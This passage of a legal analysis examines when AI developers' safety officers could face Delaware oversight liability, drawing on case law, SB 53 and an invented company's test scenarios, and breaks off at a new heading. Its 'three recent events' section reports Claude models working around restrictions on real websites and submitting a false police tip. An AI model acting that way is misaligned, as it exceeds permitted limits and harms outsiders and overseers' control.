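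Will (2026) dismissed the suit in *Marchner v. Riley*, holding that an oversight claim requires evidence of "non-compliance with positive law within the corporation", meaning enacted rules such as statutes and regulations. Falling forecasts, credit downgrades and risky loans were business risks. She relied on the 2009 dismissal of a suit over Citigroup's losses on subprime mortgages, in which the judge warned that oversight liability for business risk would "eviscerate the core protections of the business judgment rule". Every bad investment has warning signs in hindsight, and if business risks counted, a stockholder could call each of those signs a red flag.

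Another limit is that the violation must be inside the company. The fraud happened at the asset manager, and Will held that the bank's directors had no duty to monitor another company's compliance. Sidley's *Bad Investments, Not Bad Faith* concluded that oversight is about internal compliance, not detecting wrongdoing by outsiders. That could matter a great deal to an AI developer, because many of the dangers its safety staff look for come from outsiders who misuse the model. The analogy is imperfect, though, because B. Riley did not control the asset manager, whereas a developer controls its own model and can close a user's account.

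An earlier case shows that a company can take a large business risk without an oversight breach. ProAssurance, which insures doctors and hospitals against malpractice claims, took on a much larger client than usual, and the claims exceeded its reserves. Morris James' *In Re ProAssurance Corp. Stockholder Derivative Litig* (2024) puts the resulting loss at $51.5 million. An internal presentation attributed the loss to a "lack of underwriting discipline" and described the policy as severely underpriced over four years. Will dismissed the suit in 2023 because the directors had been "consistently—even painfully—involved" in monitoring the company's reserves. A frank internal review is evidence that something went wrong, but a safety team's honest account of a failed test should not by itself establish bad faith.

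These rulings are weaker authority than they appear, because Will decided all three and had other reasons for dismissing each case. In *Marchner*, the directors had hired two law firms to investigate once the fraud came to light, which alone would have defeated a claim of conscious disregard.

The SolarWinds case is closer to AI. Hackers broke into the software company's systems and used them to reach the confidential information of thousands of its customers, and stockholders sued the directors. According to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Claims Alleging Breaches Of Fiduciary Duty* (2022), the judge, Vice Chancellor Glasscock, regarded cybersecurity as "mission critical" for online service providers but still dismissed the claims. Directors can therefore defend poorly against a danger central to their business without breaching the duty of oversight.

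Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* notes that the oversight claims that had survived until then generally involved violations of law or regulation. That pattern describes past cases and leaves room for an exception. In May 2023 the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the dismissal in *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2023), a short order that adopted Glasscock's reasons without adding any. The Supreme Court has not chosen between the definitions. The most recent ruling, Zurn's Boeing opinion of August 2026, leaves room for both because her test covers lawbreaking and other serious harm.

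### A dangerous capability that breaks no law

The two definitions lead to the same result more often than their wording suggests. Breaking the law is never a legitimate business choice, so an officer who knows of a violation and chooses to do nothing is almost certainly acting in bad faith. Accepting a lawful risk often is legitimate, and even Laster wrote that the business judgment rule protects the response to a red flag unless there is evidence of bad faith or disloyalty. An officer who considers a lawful risk, reports it to the right people and agrees to accept it is therefore probably protected from liability under either definition.

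The two definitions give different results when an officer knows of a serious but lawful danger and neither deals with it nor tells anyone. For example, a test might show that a model gives real help to someone making a pathogen, and the head of safety might conceal the result. That would be a failure to respond to a red flag under Laster's definition, but under Will's there would be no oversight claim unless some law required the test, the report or a safeguard.

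A company could still have another claim under Will's definition. An officer's duty as an agent to pass on information, which Strine applied in *Hampshire*, depends on what the company would want to know, not on whether anyone broke the law. The difference between the definitions therefore matters least when the officer hid something, and more when the officer is accused of reporting a danger and then doing nothing more about it.

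Timing is a harder problem for plaintiffs. Laster wrote of evidence that the company "is suffering or will suffer harm", but a capability test shows only that harm is possible. In a 2022 case about natural gas safety, which Will cites in Segway, the court held that a board's knowledge of "general risks" was not a red flag for the specific disaster that followed. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Potentially Unfinished Leadership Business from the McDonald’s Decisions* (2023) notes that no definition of a red flag is universally accepted. It quotes one under which the information must give the board "an immediately known duty to act". Bad news that arrives gradually may never meet that definition, because no single report gives much warning of the eventual harm.

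Warnings about AI often come gradually, as test scores that rise a little with each model. Safety frameworks may help a plaintiff in such cases. A result above a framework's threshold is hard to dismiss as insignificant, because the company had already decided that such a result calls for action.

Laster and Will also differ on whose harm counts. Laster's definition refers to harm to the corporation, so a danger to the public matters because it would bring lawsuits, lost customers or new restrictions. Will's closing formula in the Segway case covers central compliance risks that threaten "the company or others", so it includes harm to outsiders but applies only to compliance risks.

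### What lawyers have written about AI

Most published work on AI and oversight concerns companies that use AI systems, not the developers that build the most capable ones. Pierluigi Matera's *Algorithmic Oversight* argues that AI changes the evidence of good faith but not the legal standard. The paper focuses on companies that rely on AI to spot fraud, sort complaints or monitor compliance. If such a system misses a problem, the directors have not ignored a warning, because they never received one.

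But Matera also describes a second kind of warning, which is a sign that the monitoring system itself is failing. His examples in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* include a falling rate of alerts, or alerts that don't match what regulators and whistleblowers are reporting. This applies directly to AI developers that use one model to monitor another. A head of safety who learns that the monitor misses a large share of bad behaviour has received this kind of warning, even if nobody can point to a particular incident. Matera thinks that officers close to such systems must pass credible warnings up and not suppress them, and he writes that red flags have never been limited to explicit alerts of wrongdoing. That puts him nearer to Laster than to Will, although he published both essays weeks before the *Marchner* ruling.

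Patrick Meson, a corporate counsel at a New York investment bank, went further in June 2026, arguing that the decision to deploy or build AI is "a Caremark event" and that directors and officers can be exposed to liability before the system is in use. He reads the duty as covering the systems through which a company manages its "material risks", which is much broader than legal compliance.

That overstates the danger to individuals. Meson accepts that liability requires bad faith, and a company that buys or builds an AI system with too little paperwork has usually been careless at worst. He bases his account on five Delaware cases and leaves out *Marchner*, the main obstacle to it. His argument about control is more useful. He says a company that builds its own application on another developer's model is more accountable than one that merely subscribes to a tool, because it makes more of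 the design choices. By that logic, the developer of the underlying model has the weakest grounds for blaming others, because it chooses the training data and the safeguards.

Bongiorno and colleagues, lawyers at WilmerHale, are more cautious and treat the question as open. They point out that AI systems are often black boxes, which makes it harder to monitor them and to work out afterwards what went wrong. This could help either side, because an officer can say that nobody understood the warning, and a plaintiff can answer that the company knew it did not understand its own product.

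Meson and Matera also differ over what counts as evidence of good practice. Matera wants a record of genuine attention to the risk, such as minutes, reviews and clear lines of responsibility. Meson expects courts to measure companies against the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but admits that few decisions have yet cited it by name. Such an outside standard fits a negligence case better than an oversight case, because a company can fall short of a voluntary guide in good faith. The guide would carry more weight if the law required companies to follow it. Since 2025, legislators have done something close to that with developers' own safety frameworks.

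### Laws that make safety promises binding

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to a developer that has trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and whose corporate group had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Such a developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risk and what it will do about it.

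For oversight claims, the important part of SB 53 is the duty to follow the framework a company publishes. Since the start of 2026, a company that skips a safety test promised in that framework breaks the law, not just a promise. The violation takes place inside the company, so it meets both of the requirements Will set out in *Marchner*. For the largest developers, the disagreement over harm and illegality therefore matters much less than it did.

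The Act also requires a large developer to give safety staff an anonymous way to report dangers and violations. The developer must share these reports with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, though anyone accused in a report does not receive it. An officer who receives a report will find it hard to deny having seen the warning in it.

The Act covers only catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The Act does not ban dangerous capabilities, and a developer can weaken its own framework if it publishes the change and its reasons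 within 30 days.

Developers have also separated their legal promises from their voluntary ones. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 alongside its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI also has separate documents for the two. Breaching the voluntary document does not automatically violate SB 53, so a plaintiff has to check which document contains the broken promise. However, SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that publicly claims to follow a voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it could break that rule.

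New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act largely follows California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the amendments removed that ban. Under the ban, a test result showing a dangerous capability might itself have been evidence that releasing the model was illegal.

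The European Union's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce "systemic" risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Providers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

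The code could help a plaintiff establish an officer's area of responsibility. Signatories must assign responsibility for systemic risk at several levels, including a committee or independent body that oversees it, executives who manage it, and at least one executive who supports and monitors that work but doesn't run the business that creates the risk. A company that has documented these assignments for EU regulators would struggle to argue in a Delaware court that no particular officer was responsible.

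| Rule | What the developer must do | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum fine | Can it fine an individual? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, California | Publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation | No | In force since 1 January 2026 |
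| RAISE Act, New York | Publish a safety framework and follow it | 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | No | Signed and amended; due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, with the code of practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; signatories also send the EU's AI Office a framework and a report on each model | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission's power to fine since 2 August 2026 |

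Under all three rules, the company pays the fine, so a safety executive would face personal liability only indirectly, if the company or its stockholders sued to recover what the violation had cost. Recovering a $1 million fine would hardly justify the legal fees. The larger losses would come from an accident, and the plaintiff would have to connect those losses to the violation the officer ignored.

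One of these laws is European, but that should not matter. In a 2016 case about Qualcomm, stockholders relied on the findings of competition authorities in Asia, including a Chinese fine of $975 million. The Court of Chancery dismissed the suit because the directors had not acted in bad faith, not because the law was foreign.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot repeal those laws, and Meson noted in June 2026 that Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI statute. If Congress preempted the state laws or a court struck them down, a developer's framework would become an ordinary promise again in the United States, and the choice between Laster's definition and Will's would matter again.

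### Three recent events

Recent events show how these tests would work in practice. Nothing in them establishes that anyone breached a duty.

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies, and that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case in July, according to *Fortune*, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

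The actions did not obviously break any law. Offences such as computer intrusion and false reports to the police generally require a person to act knowingly or intentionally, and Anthropic described the actions as unintended. SB 53 requires a report when a model deceives its developer to escape control, but only if the episode shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, and a spam tip seems well short of that. There was probably no red flag under Will's definition, but there may have been a small one under Laster's, because a company whose models misuse government websites can expect trouble with the government.

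The episode probably fell within the area of responsibility of whoever supervised the tests and the models' internet access. It may also have fallen within the Responsible Scaling Officer's, depending on how Anthropic divides the work. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip "unacceptable". But Anthropic then published its findings and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations, which is the opposite of conscious disregard. A similar episode in 2027 would be more serious, because Anthropic's managers could no longer call the behaviour unexpected.

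The second event was a test finding rather than an accident. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. It ran the tests with safeguards off and no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. The institute concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "Critical" rating of both models for cyber risk.

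The chain of responsibility here is fairly clear, running from the research lead for cybersecurity through the head of safety to the chief executive. They almost certainly saw the warning, since OpenAI assigned the rating itself. The capability broke no law. A customer who used the model to break into a network would commit a crime, but under *Marchner* an outsider's crime is not a violation inside OpenAI.

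If OpenAI's framework under SB 53 requires particular safeguards for a model rated "Critical", leaving them out would violate the Act. An officer who knew of that omission and kept quiet would have ignored evidence of illegality. Even without the Act, the rating would matter under Laster's definition, because OpenAI had defined "Critical" in advance as a level that calls for safeguards.

The third event is the hardest. In February 2026 an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed it, and some wanted to alert the police. The company banned the account but, seeing no credible and imminent threat, did not contact the police until after the attack. Families of victims have since sued OpenAI.

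OpenAI probably had no legal duty to report the account in June 2025. The US Stored Communications Act allows providers to tell the authorities about an emergency that threatens lives, but does not require them to. SB 53 was not yet in force, and an attack with eight deaths falls far below its threshold of 50. If no other law applied, an oversight claim would therefore fail at the first step under Will's definition. It would also face the objection that someone outside the company committed the violence.

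Under Laster's definition, a threat to other people's lives could also be a red flag for the company, because lawsuits might follow. The warning was the responsibility of the staff who investigate misuse and their managers, and not obviously of the people who test models for catastrophic capabilities. According to the *Journal*, it also reached company leaders, who decided against calling the police. In *Teligent*, by contrast, managers allegedly kept information from the board. People who discuss a warning and make a decision have not ignored it, even if the decision was wrong, so a plaintiff would need evidence that the discussion was a pretence.

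The next flagged account would be different, because after February 2026 nobody in charge of misuse at OpenAI could treat the link between a violent conversation and a real attack as theoretical.

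## Four worked cases: when a safety executive would be liable

A flagged account or a failed test can lead to personal liability only if the plaintiff wins on several separate points. No Delaware opinion sets them out as one list, but the rulings on directors and officers supply an answer, or part of one, to each of these questions:

1. Is the person an officer? An employee who is not an officer still has to pass on information as an agent, but owes no duty of oversight.
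2. Was the matter in the person's area of responsibility? What the board actually assigned matters more than the title, and a grave enough red flag may be an exception.
3. Was there a red flag? Evidence that the company is breaking the law satisfies every judge's definition. Judges disagree about dangers that break no law.
4. Did the person know of it? An agent can fail in the duty to inform by missing what he or she should have known, but bad faith requires actual knowledge. A judge may infer knowledge from the person's job.
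5. Was the response absent, weak or honest? According to Laster, a claim is sound if the person had notice of serious misconduct and "simply brushed it off or otherwise failed to investigate". A weak response is not bad faith unless it was a pretence.
6. Did the ignored problem cause the loss? Zurn required the warning to resemble the harm closely enough that ignoring it brought the harm about.

The bad-faith requirement is the best established of these points, since every Court of Chancery judge who has ruled on an officer's oversight has applied it. The exception for matters outside an officer's area is the least established, because no ruling has depended on it. Delaware law also presumes that officers act in good faith, so the plaintiff has to prove bad faith.

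An information-systems claim needs no red flag, because the complaint is that the officer knowingly never looked for problems.

### An invented company

Pellworth is an imaginary Delaware corporation that trains models large enough for California's SB 53 to apply. The safety framework it publishes to comply with that law requires staff to have each new model attempt 50 attacks on copies of power companies' control networks. If more than 10 succeed, Pellworth may not release the model until it has added safeguards and repeated the test.

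The newest model succeeds in 31. Pellworth releases it without new safeguards, and four months later criminals use it to cut off a city's electricity for three days, causing $1.4 billion in damage. Pellworth pays $480 million to settle claims and loses contracts worth $120 million.

Pellworth's board appointed the safety executive by resolution, so she is an officer. Her written duties are to run the tests and, before any release, to tell the board about any score above the limit. In each case below, someone entitled to sue on the company's behalf has done so.

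### Case A: the score is missing from the board papers

The test team emails the safety executive the score. A week later the board meets to approve the release. In her paper for the meeting, she reports that testing is complete but leaves out the score.

A claim against her would probably survive a motion to dismiss. If the judge found after a trial that she had kept the score from the directors on purpose, she would probably be liable for at least part of the $600 million. The closest ruling is Teligent, where two officers allegedly kept an FDA inspection out of the directors' slides. She has a weaker defense than they had, because her job description specified exactly what to report and when.

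Her position is better in another respect, because the FDA's letters recorded possible violations and a test score does not. Pellworth had broken no law when she wrote her paper, since the framework restricts only the release. Under Will's narrower definition, the score became evidence of illegality when the model went on sale. From then on she knew that the company was breaking the law, and she said nothing for four months.

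Her best defence is that she did not believe the score. Perhaps she thought a setup error had given the model a password. Zurn wrote that a court does not infer bad faith in hindsight if someone assessing a legal risk honestly believed that the company was acting lawfully and taking steps to fix any breach. An email from that week ordering a repeat of the test would therefore probably clear her at trial. Without one, a judge would be unlikely to accept her explanation on a motion to dismiss.

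She could also argue that her silence made no difference. McCormick dismissed the claim against Teligent's finance chief partly because she could not see what harm his silence had caused. If the minutes show that Pellworth's directors knowingly released an earlier model that succeeded in 29 attacks, they might well have released this one too.

The loss must also come from the risk the test measured. Here the test measured attacks on power networks, and such an attack caused the loss. If Pellworth had lost the same $600 million because the model leaked customers' data, the claim would fail, because the score would have been a warning about a different risk.

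Pellworth's lawyers might point out that the attackers were outsiders, and Will ruled in *Marchner* that directors had no duty to detect another company's fraud. But the violation the safety executive ignored was Pellworth's own release.

### Case B: the board overrules her

This time she gives the score to the chief executive and, in writing, to the whole board, and recommends a delay. The chief executive replies that a competitor is about to release a similar model. The directors vote to go ahead, and she stays in her job.

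An oversight claim against her should fail at the first stage. Under the McDonald's ruling, an officer must deal with a red flag or report it upward. She could not block the release herself, so her duty was to report it. Agency law leads to the same result. Under the *Restatement* passage that Laster quoted, an agent has done enough if she makes a reasonable effort to inform the principal in line with the principal's instructions. None of the rulings on officers requires someone in her position to resign.

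The better argument against her is about what she does after the vote. SB 53 requires Pellworth to publish a report on the new model. If she signs one stating that the company followed its framework, she is helping to carry out and conceal a violation she knows about, and her earlier warning would only prove that she knew. She does not breach her duty just by staying in the job and running tests on the next model.

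#### Is telling the chief executive enough?

Laster wrote that officers should report to "more senior officers or to the board", and McCormick repeated that wording. Read literally, the "or" means a report to the chief executive is enough.

The Teligent case makes that reading risky. The chief executive already knew about the FDA inspection, yet the claim against Richardson, the chief scientific officer, survived. Richardson had also advised against putting the inspection in the slides, so he was more exposed than an officer who tells the boss and hears nothing back. McCormick did not discuss whether the chief executive's knowledge helped Richardson. In *Hampshire*, taking doubts about expense claims to superiors was evidence of good faith, but a knowingly false entry in the books should have been reported to the board.

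These rulings suggest, though they do not establish, that telling the chief executive is enough as long as the officer honestly expects the chief executive to act on the warning or pass it on. It is no longer enough if the chief executive is part of the problem, or if the officer learns that the directors never heard the warning.

Pellworth's safety executive would risk liability sooner, because the board had told her to report to it directly. The board could change that instruction, but managers would then decide what the board heard, the same arrangement that exposed Teligent's directors to an information-systems claim.

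#### What happens to the people who overruled her

Once the directors have her report, they know about the score too, though how much they know depends on how clearly she wrote it. Teligent's administrator relied on three cases in which claims that directors had ignored red flags went forward, and McCormick distinguished all three. At the drug company Clovis Oncology, the directors reviewed detailed information about a drug trial at every board meeting. In another case, the board's own public filings had disclosed a former employee's lawsuit and a Justice Department subpoena. At Boeing, the minutes showed that the directors had discussed the first 737 MAX crash, in 2018, and decided against an internal investigation. Teligent's directors, by contrast, had only management's version of events.

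Pellworth's directors would have little room to misunderstand a paper stating that the model succeeded in 31 attacks against a limit of 10 and that releasing it would violate SB 53. If the paper mentioned only "some elevated results, under review", its author might still bear most of the risk of liability.

SB 53 applies to Pellworth, and directors have no discretion to make the company break the law. They could instead have raised the limit from 10 to 35 and published the change with their reasons, as the Act allows. That might have been reckless, but it would be much harder to call illegal. If Pellworth were too small for SB 53 and its framework were voluntary, the directors would have made a business decision to accept a risk, which the business judgment rule would normally protect, and probably nobody would be personally liable.

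#### The Massey claim

A plaintiff suing the directors and chief executive would have a more direct claim than failure of oversight, known as a Massey claim after the coal company Massey Energy. In 2011 the Court of Chancery considered allegations that Massey's chief executive had knowingly broken mine safety laws and put miners at risk to cut costs, and that the board had let him. The court held that a fiduciary cannot be loyal to a company "by knowingly causing it to seek profit by violating the law".

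A Massey claim is about choosing to break the law for the company's benefit, whereas an oversight claim is about failing to find or respond to a problem. Laster described a Massey claim as "not technically an oversight claim" but similar in feel, while Zurn treated it as the most extreme form of an oversight claim. Either way, the defendant's wish for the company to make money is no defence.

Massey matters for AI because the fines are small. SB 53's maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and Pellworth might expect to earn $50 million by releasing its model a month early. A chief executive who thinks only about money would release the model and pay the fine. Under Massey that decision is disloyal, and the chief executive could owe the company whatever the violation cost it, not just the fine.

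Massey claims rarely fit the facts. The Boeing stockholders brought one, arguing that the board had approved production schedules the company could not meet safely or legally. Zurn rejected it because the stockholders did not allege that the schedules broke any law, and because Boeing had repeatedly delayed its plans. In December 2022, for example, managers who had marked staffing, quality and supply as risks also pushed their production targets back by months. By the same reasoning, an aggressive release date does not support a Massey claim without a known violation of law, even if the safety team objects to the date.

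Plaintiffs can plead oversight and Massey claims together. Mondaq's *Delaware Court of Chancery Sustains Caremark Claims in Shareholder Derivative Action* describes a suit over Regions Bank, which had paid a $50 million penalty and about $141 million to customers in a settlement with the federal consumer finance regulator. The stockholder brought both claims against the directors and separate fiduciary claims against officers. The court let oversight claims go forward.

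Pellworth's directors would answer that they had read their framework differently, for instance by counting existing safeguards as new ones. An honest mistake about what the law requires is a good defence, but the safety executive's written warning makes their claim much less believable.

### Case C: the test is too easy

Here the safety executive never learns that the model is dangerous, so she hides nothing. Her team runs all 50 attacks but gives the model only a few minutes for each, and none of the software that real attackers use. The model succeeds in 6, so Pellworth releases it. After the blackout, outside researchers repeat the test properly, and the model succeeds in 31.

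She should win, even if her testing was far below other developers' standards. No red flag reached her, so the plaintiff has to argue that she made no good faith effort to look for danger, but she ran a testing programme. Zurn quoted an earlier statement that there is "a vast difference" between a flawed effort to carry out a duty and conscious disregard of it. Calling the testing grossly negligent would not help the plaintiff either, since McCormick dismissed that kind of claim against Teligent's officers.

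The plaintiff's best reply comes from the Blue Bell case. As McCormick recounts, the trial judge first dismissed that suit because the ice cream company had a sanitation manual, written procedures and managers who reported to the board. He thought the stockholder was really complaining that the controls had not worked. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed him because the directors heard about food safety only when managers chose to tell them. McCormick concluded from such cases that a judge must look for some sign that a system is effective, not merely that it exists. A plaintiff could argue that a test almost no model could fail is not a sign of an effective system.

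That argument has two weaknesses. The Blue Bell ruling was about whether the board had any system of its own for hearing about food safety, not about how good the company's laboratory tests were. A court judging the quality of a test for dangerous capabilities would also face technical questions on which experts disagree.

A stricter approach might suit officers. In a 2016 article that Laster quoted in a footnote, the law professor Paul McGreal suggested that a chief compliance officer could breach the duty by completely failing to carry out any one part of a compliance programme, such as training, monitoring or auditing. On that view, a safety executive who tested models before release but had no way of monitoring them afterwards could be liable. Laster did not adopt the suggestion, and liability would still require bad faith.

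If a tester had emailed her, "With the usual tools it gets 30", the result could be the opposite, because she would have known about the danger and Case C would become Case A. Her position would be worse still if she had set the short time limit so that the model would pass.

Her budget matters too. The federal sentencing guidelines that Laster relied on call for people who run compliance programmes to have "adequate resources". The guidelines do not decide whether an officer is liable, but they give a judge a reason to ask who underfunded the programme. Suppose she asked for twelve testers and the chief executive allowed four. Her request is evidence of good faith, and the chief executive now knows that the testing is understaffed. If she never asked, she was careless, but that is not bad faith unless she knew that four people could not do the job.

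The safety executive would put herself at risk if she asked for twelve, got four and then assured the board that testing was adequate. Directors may rely in good faith on what officers tell them, so a false assurance would help protect the directors while exposing her to liability.

### Case D: "not my area"

The test team emails the score and copies in the head of product, who is also an officer. He replies "not my area" and keeps preparing the launch. As in Case A, the safety executive leaves the score out of the board papers.

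This is the least predictable of the four cases. Laster used those words as an example of how an officer may not dismiss credible evidence of lawbreaking, but the remark was tentative. Will summarised Laster's opinion as confining officers to their own areas "barring extreme facts". The closest ruling, McCormick's dismissal of the claim against Teligent's finance chief, favours the head of product. But nobody had accused the finance chief of hiding the FDA's findings, so McCormick did not have to consider the exception for extreme facts.

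The head of product can persuasively explain that he assumed the safety executive would handle the email, since she had also received it and handling it was her job. Officers may trust their colleagues unless they have a reason not to. A judge who accepted that he believed she would handle it could not find bad faith, however dismissive his reply was.

The explanation fails if he knew she had stayed silent. Launch plans normally go to the board as well, so he might have read her paper and attended the meeting where no one mentioned the score. He would then have known that the directors were about to approve an illegal release without knowing the most important fact. On those allegations the claim would probably survive a motion to dismiss, because the law would have required him only to send one message to the chief executive or a director.

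It's also doubtful that the matter was outside his area. He was responsible for product releases, which the framework restricted, although testing belonged to the safety executive. A plaintiff would look at what the board had assigned him. If that included checking that products met legal conditions before launch, he would be wrong to say the matter was outside his area. If he went ahead knowing that the release was illegal, the plaintiff could bring a Massey claim against him for his own part in it. McCormick's reasoning in the eXp case suggests that an officer's area hardly matters when the officer has personally taken part in disloyal conduct.

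### What the records would show

In all four cases the judge would start from documents, because nobody testifies at the dismissal stage. An executive who gives only a spoken warning may therefore be unable to rely on it at that stage. Teligent's defendants could not rely on a report to the directors that the minutes did not mention. If Pellworth's safety executive had warned the directors only by telephone in Case B, her position would look much like Case A until trial.

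Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to clearly assign responsibility for the most important risks, keep working channels for raising problems, and record their response at the time. The same habits protect an officer. A useful record for a safety executive would give the score, the limit, the date, who received the warning and what they decided.

Zurn rejected the Boeing stockholders' attempt to use a long record of problems against the defendants. The stockholders had filled 95 pages of their complaint with items from routine reports to the board. The Teligent emails hurt the defendants because they showed officers discussing what to leave out, not because they described a problem.

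An AI developer has a legitimate reason to black out parts of a report on a dangerous capability before giving it to stockholders, because the report can contain details that would help an attacker. But McDonald's blacked out parts of sentences in its documents as irrelevant, and Laster found it hard to believe that several of the cut passages really were. The cuts did not affect his decision, though he warned that this "will not always be the case". Pellworth could avoid the problem by keeping the test method in a separate document, so that the board paper with the score and the limit needs no cuts.

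## Who could sue a safety executive, and who would pay

The four Pellworth cases assumed a plaintiff with the right to sue. Few people have that right, because the claim belongs to the company. A plaintiff has to control the company or persuade a court to let them sue on its behalf, and someone has to be able to pay.

### The board

Directors can have the company sue its own officer without anyone's permission, and the business judgment rule normally protects them whether they sue or not. They do face practical obstacles. If Pellworth's complaint stated that its head of safety knew the model could attack power networks, lawyers for the blackout's victims would quote it against Pellworth, because the law usually attributes senior managers' knowledge to their company. The directors would probably want to settle with the victims first. A suit would also let the executive's lawyers question the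 directors under oath and read their emails. The company may already have given up its claims, since departing executives often negotiate a release.

Even so, a board is most likely to sue an executive who kept safety information from it. The directors have a grievance against her, and suing her supports their own defence that nobody told them. McDonald's sued Easterbrook after concluding that he had lied to its investigators. An executive who warned the board in writing, as in Case B, is a much less attractive target because her memo would be evidence that the directors had been warned. Blaming one person also carries a risk for the directors, because a stockholder could ask why everything the board knew about safety depended on her. That is close to the information-systems claim that survived against Teligent's directors.

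### A new owner

The buyer of a whole company gains control of its legal claims. Stockholders who were bought out generally lose the right to continue a derivative suit because they no longer own shares in the company. xAI's merger into SpaceX in February 2026 therefore gave SpaceX control of any claim xAI had against its managers.

Segway's suit against Judy Cai shows how few procedural obstacles an owner faces. Ninebot controlled Segway and could have it sue without satisfying the demand requirement, so Vice Chancellor Will went straight to the merits. (Ninebot already owned Segway when the alleged failures took place, but a buyer who discovers older misconduct is in much the same position.)

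Merger agreements often require the buyer to keep paying the former managers' legal costs for about six years, so a buyer that sued them could be funding both sides of the case. An AI developer's staff are also a large part of what a buyer pays for, and suing one of them could drive others away. Delaware courts normally allow about three years for such claims, but the period can run longer if the defendant hid the facts.

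### A bankruptcy administrator

The administrator in the Teligent case took over a stockholder's 2021 suit. Jenner & Block's *Delaware Court Denies Dismissal of Caremark Oversight Claims in Teligent Case* explains that this made the company itself the plaintiff, so the demand requirement no longer applied.

An administrator has few of a board's reasons not to sue. The old directors are gone, the company's reputation hardly matters, and the administrator's job is to raise money for creditors. The law firm Reed Smith says such suits are increasingly common. It also notes that directors usually keep their communications off the company's servers, but a safety executive's emails are on them.

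The plaintiff with the fewest obstacles can sue only if the company fails first. According to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November 2026 warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could cause more harm than the entire insurance industry could cover. A developer that caused such an incident might well go bankrupt, and that plaintiff would then control its claims.

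### A stockholder

A stockholder has the hardest route. The first obstacle is that a derivative plaintiff generally must have owned shares when the wrong took place. Someone who first bought Anthropic shares in the public offering of November 2026 could not normally sue over the false tip that a Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. An employee or early investor who already held shares then could.

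The second obstacle is evidence. In March 2025 the Delaware legislature narrowed stockholders' right to inspect company records, and they can now expect little beyond formal documents such as minutes and board papers. This is a particular problem when an officer has hidden something from the board. In Case A, the stockholder would receive a board paper stating that testing was complete, with no sign that a score was missing, and would not normally get the email containing the score.

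The third obstacle is the demand requirement, which ended the case against Fairhurst. A stockholder must show that at least half of the directors could not impartially decide whether to sue. Directors whom the safety executive deceived probably face no claim for ignoring red flags, so the more she concealed from them, the harder it is for a stockholder to sue her over it.

A stockholder can instead ask the board to sue. The stockholder can then sue only if the board wrongfully refuses, as Duane Morris notes. In Delaware, a stockholder who asks also gives up the argument that the directors were too compromised to decide. The business judgment rule normally protects a refusal, so this route seldom leads to court unless the directors want to sue.

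Anthropic is a useful test of the rule because the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in the company, elects most of the board. Even if every other director were too close to the seven co-founders to consider suing one of them, those directors would make up less than half of the board, so a stockholder would also have to disqualify at least one of the trust's directors. This structure makes the board harder for the founders to control, but it also protects a founder from stockholder suits.

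Where to sue can also be a problem. Delaware lets a company's charter or bylaws require stockholders to bring claims about its internal affairs in Delaware courts, and many listed companies have such a clause. If the safety executive lives in California and Delaware courts have no jurisdiction over her, the stockholder would have to ask the company to waive the clause to sue her elsewhere.

A company's status as a public benefit corporation changes little for its officers, because it gives the public no right to sue. Only shareholders with at least 2% of the shares (or, at a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less) can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit against other interests, and that suit is separate from an ordinary oversight claim. The state of incorporation matters more. Nevada law generally makes managers liable to the company only for fraud, intentional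 misconduct or a knowing violation of law, and a 2025 Texas statute gives managers of listed companies similar protection. Texas also lets those companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before bringing a derivative suit, which could mean $3 billion of stock at a company worth $100 billion. An executive who deliberately hid a test result could still be liable in either state, but Texas's ownership requirement could leave fewer shareholders able to sue.

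### People harmed by an AI system

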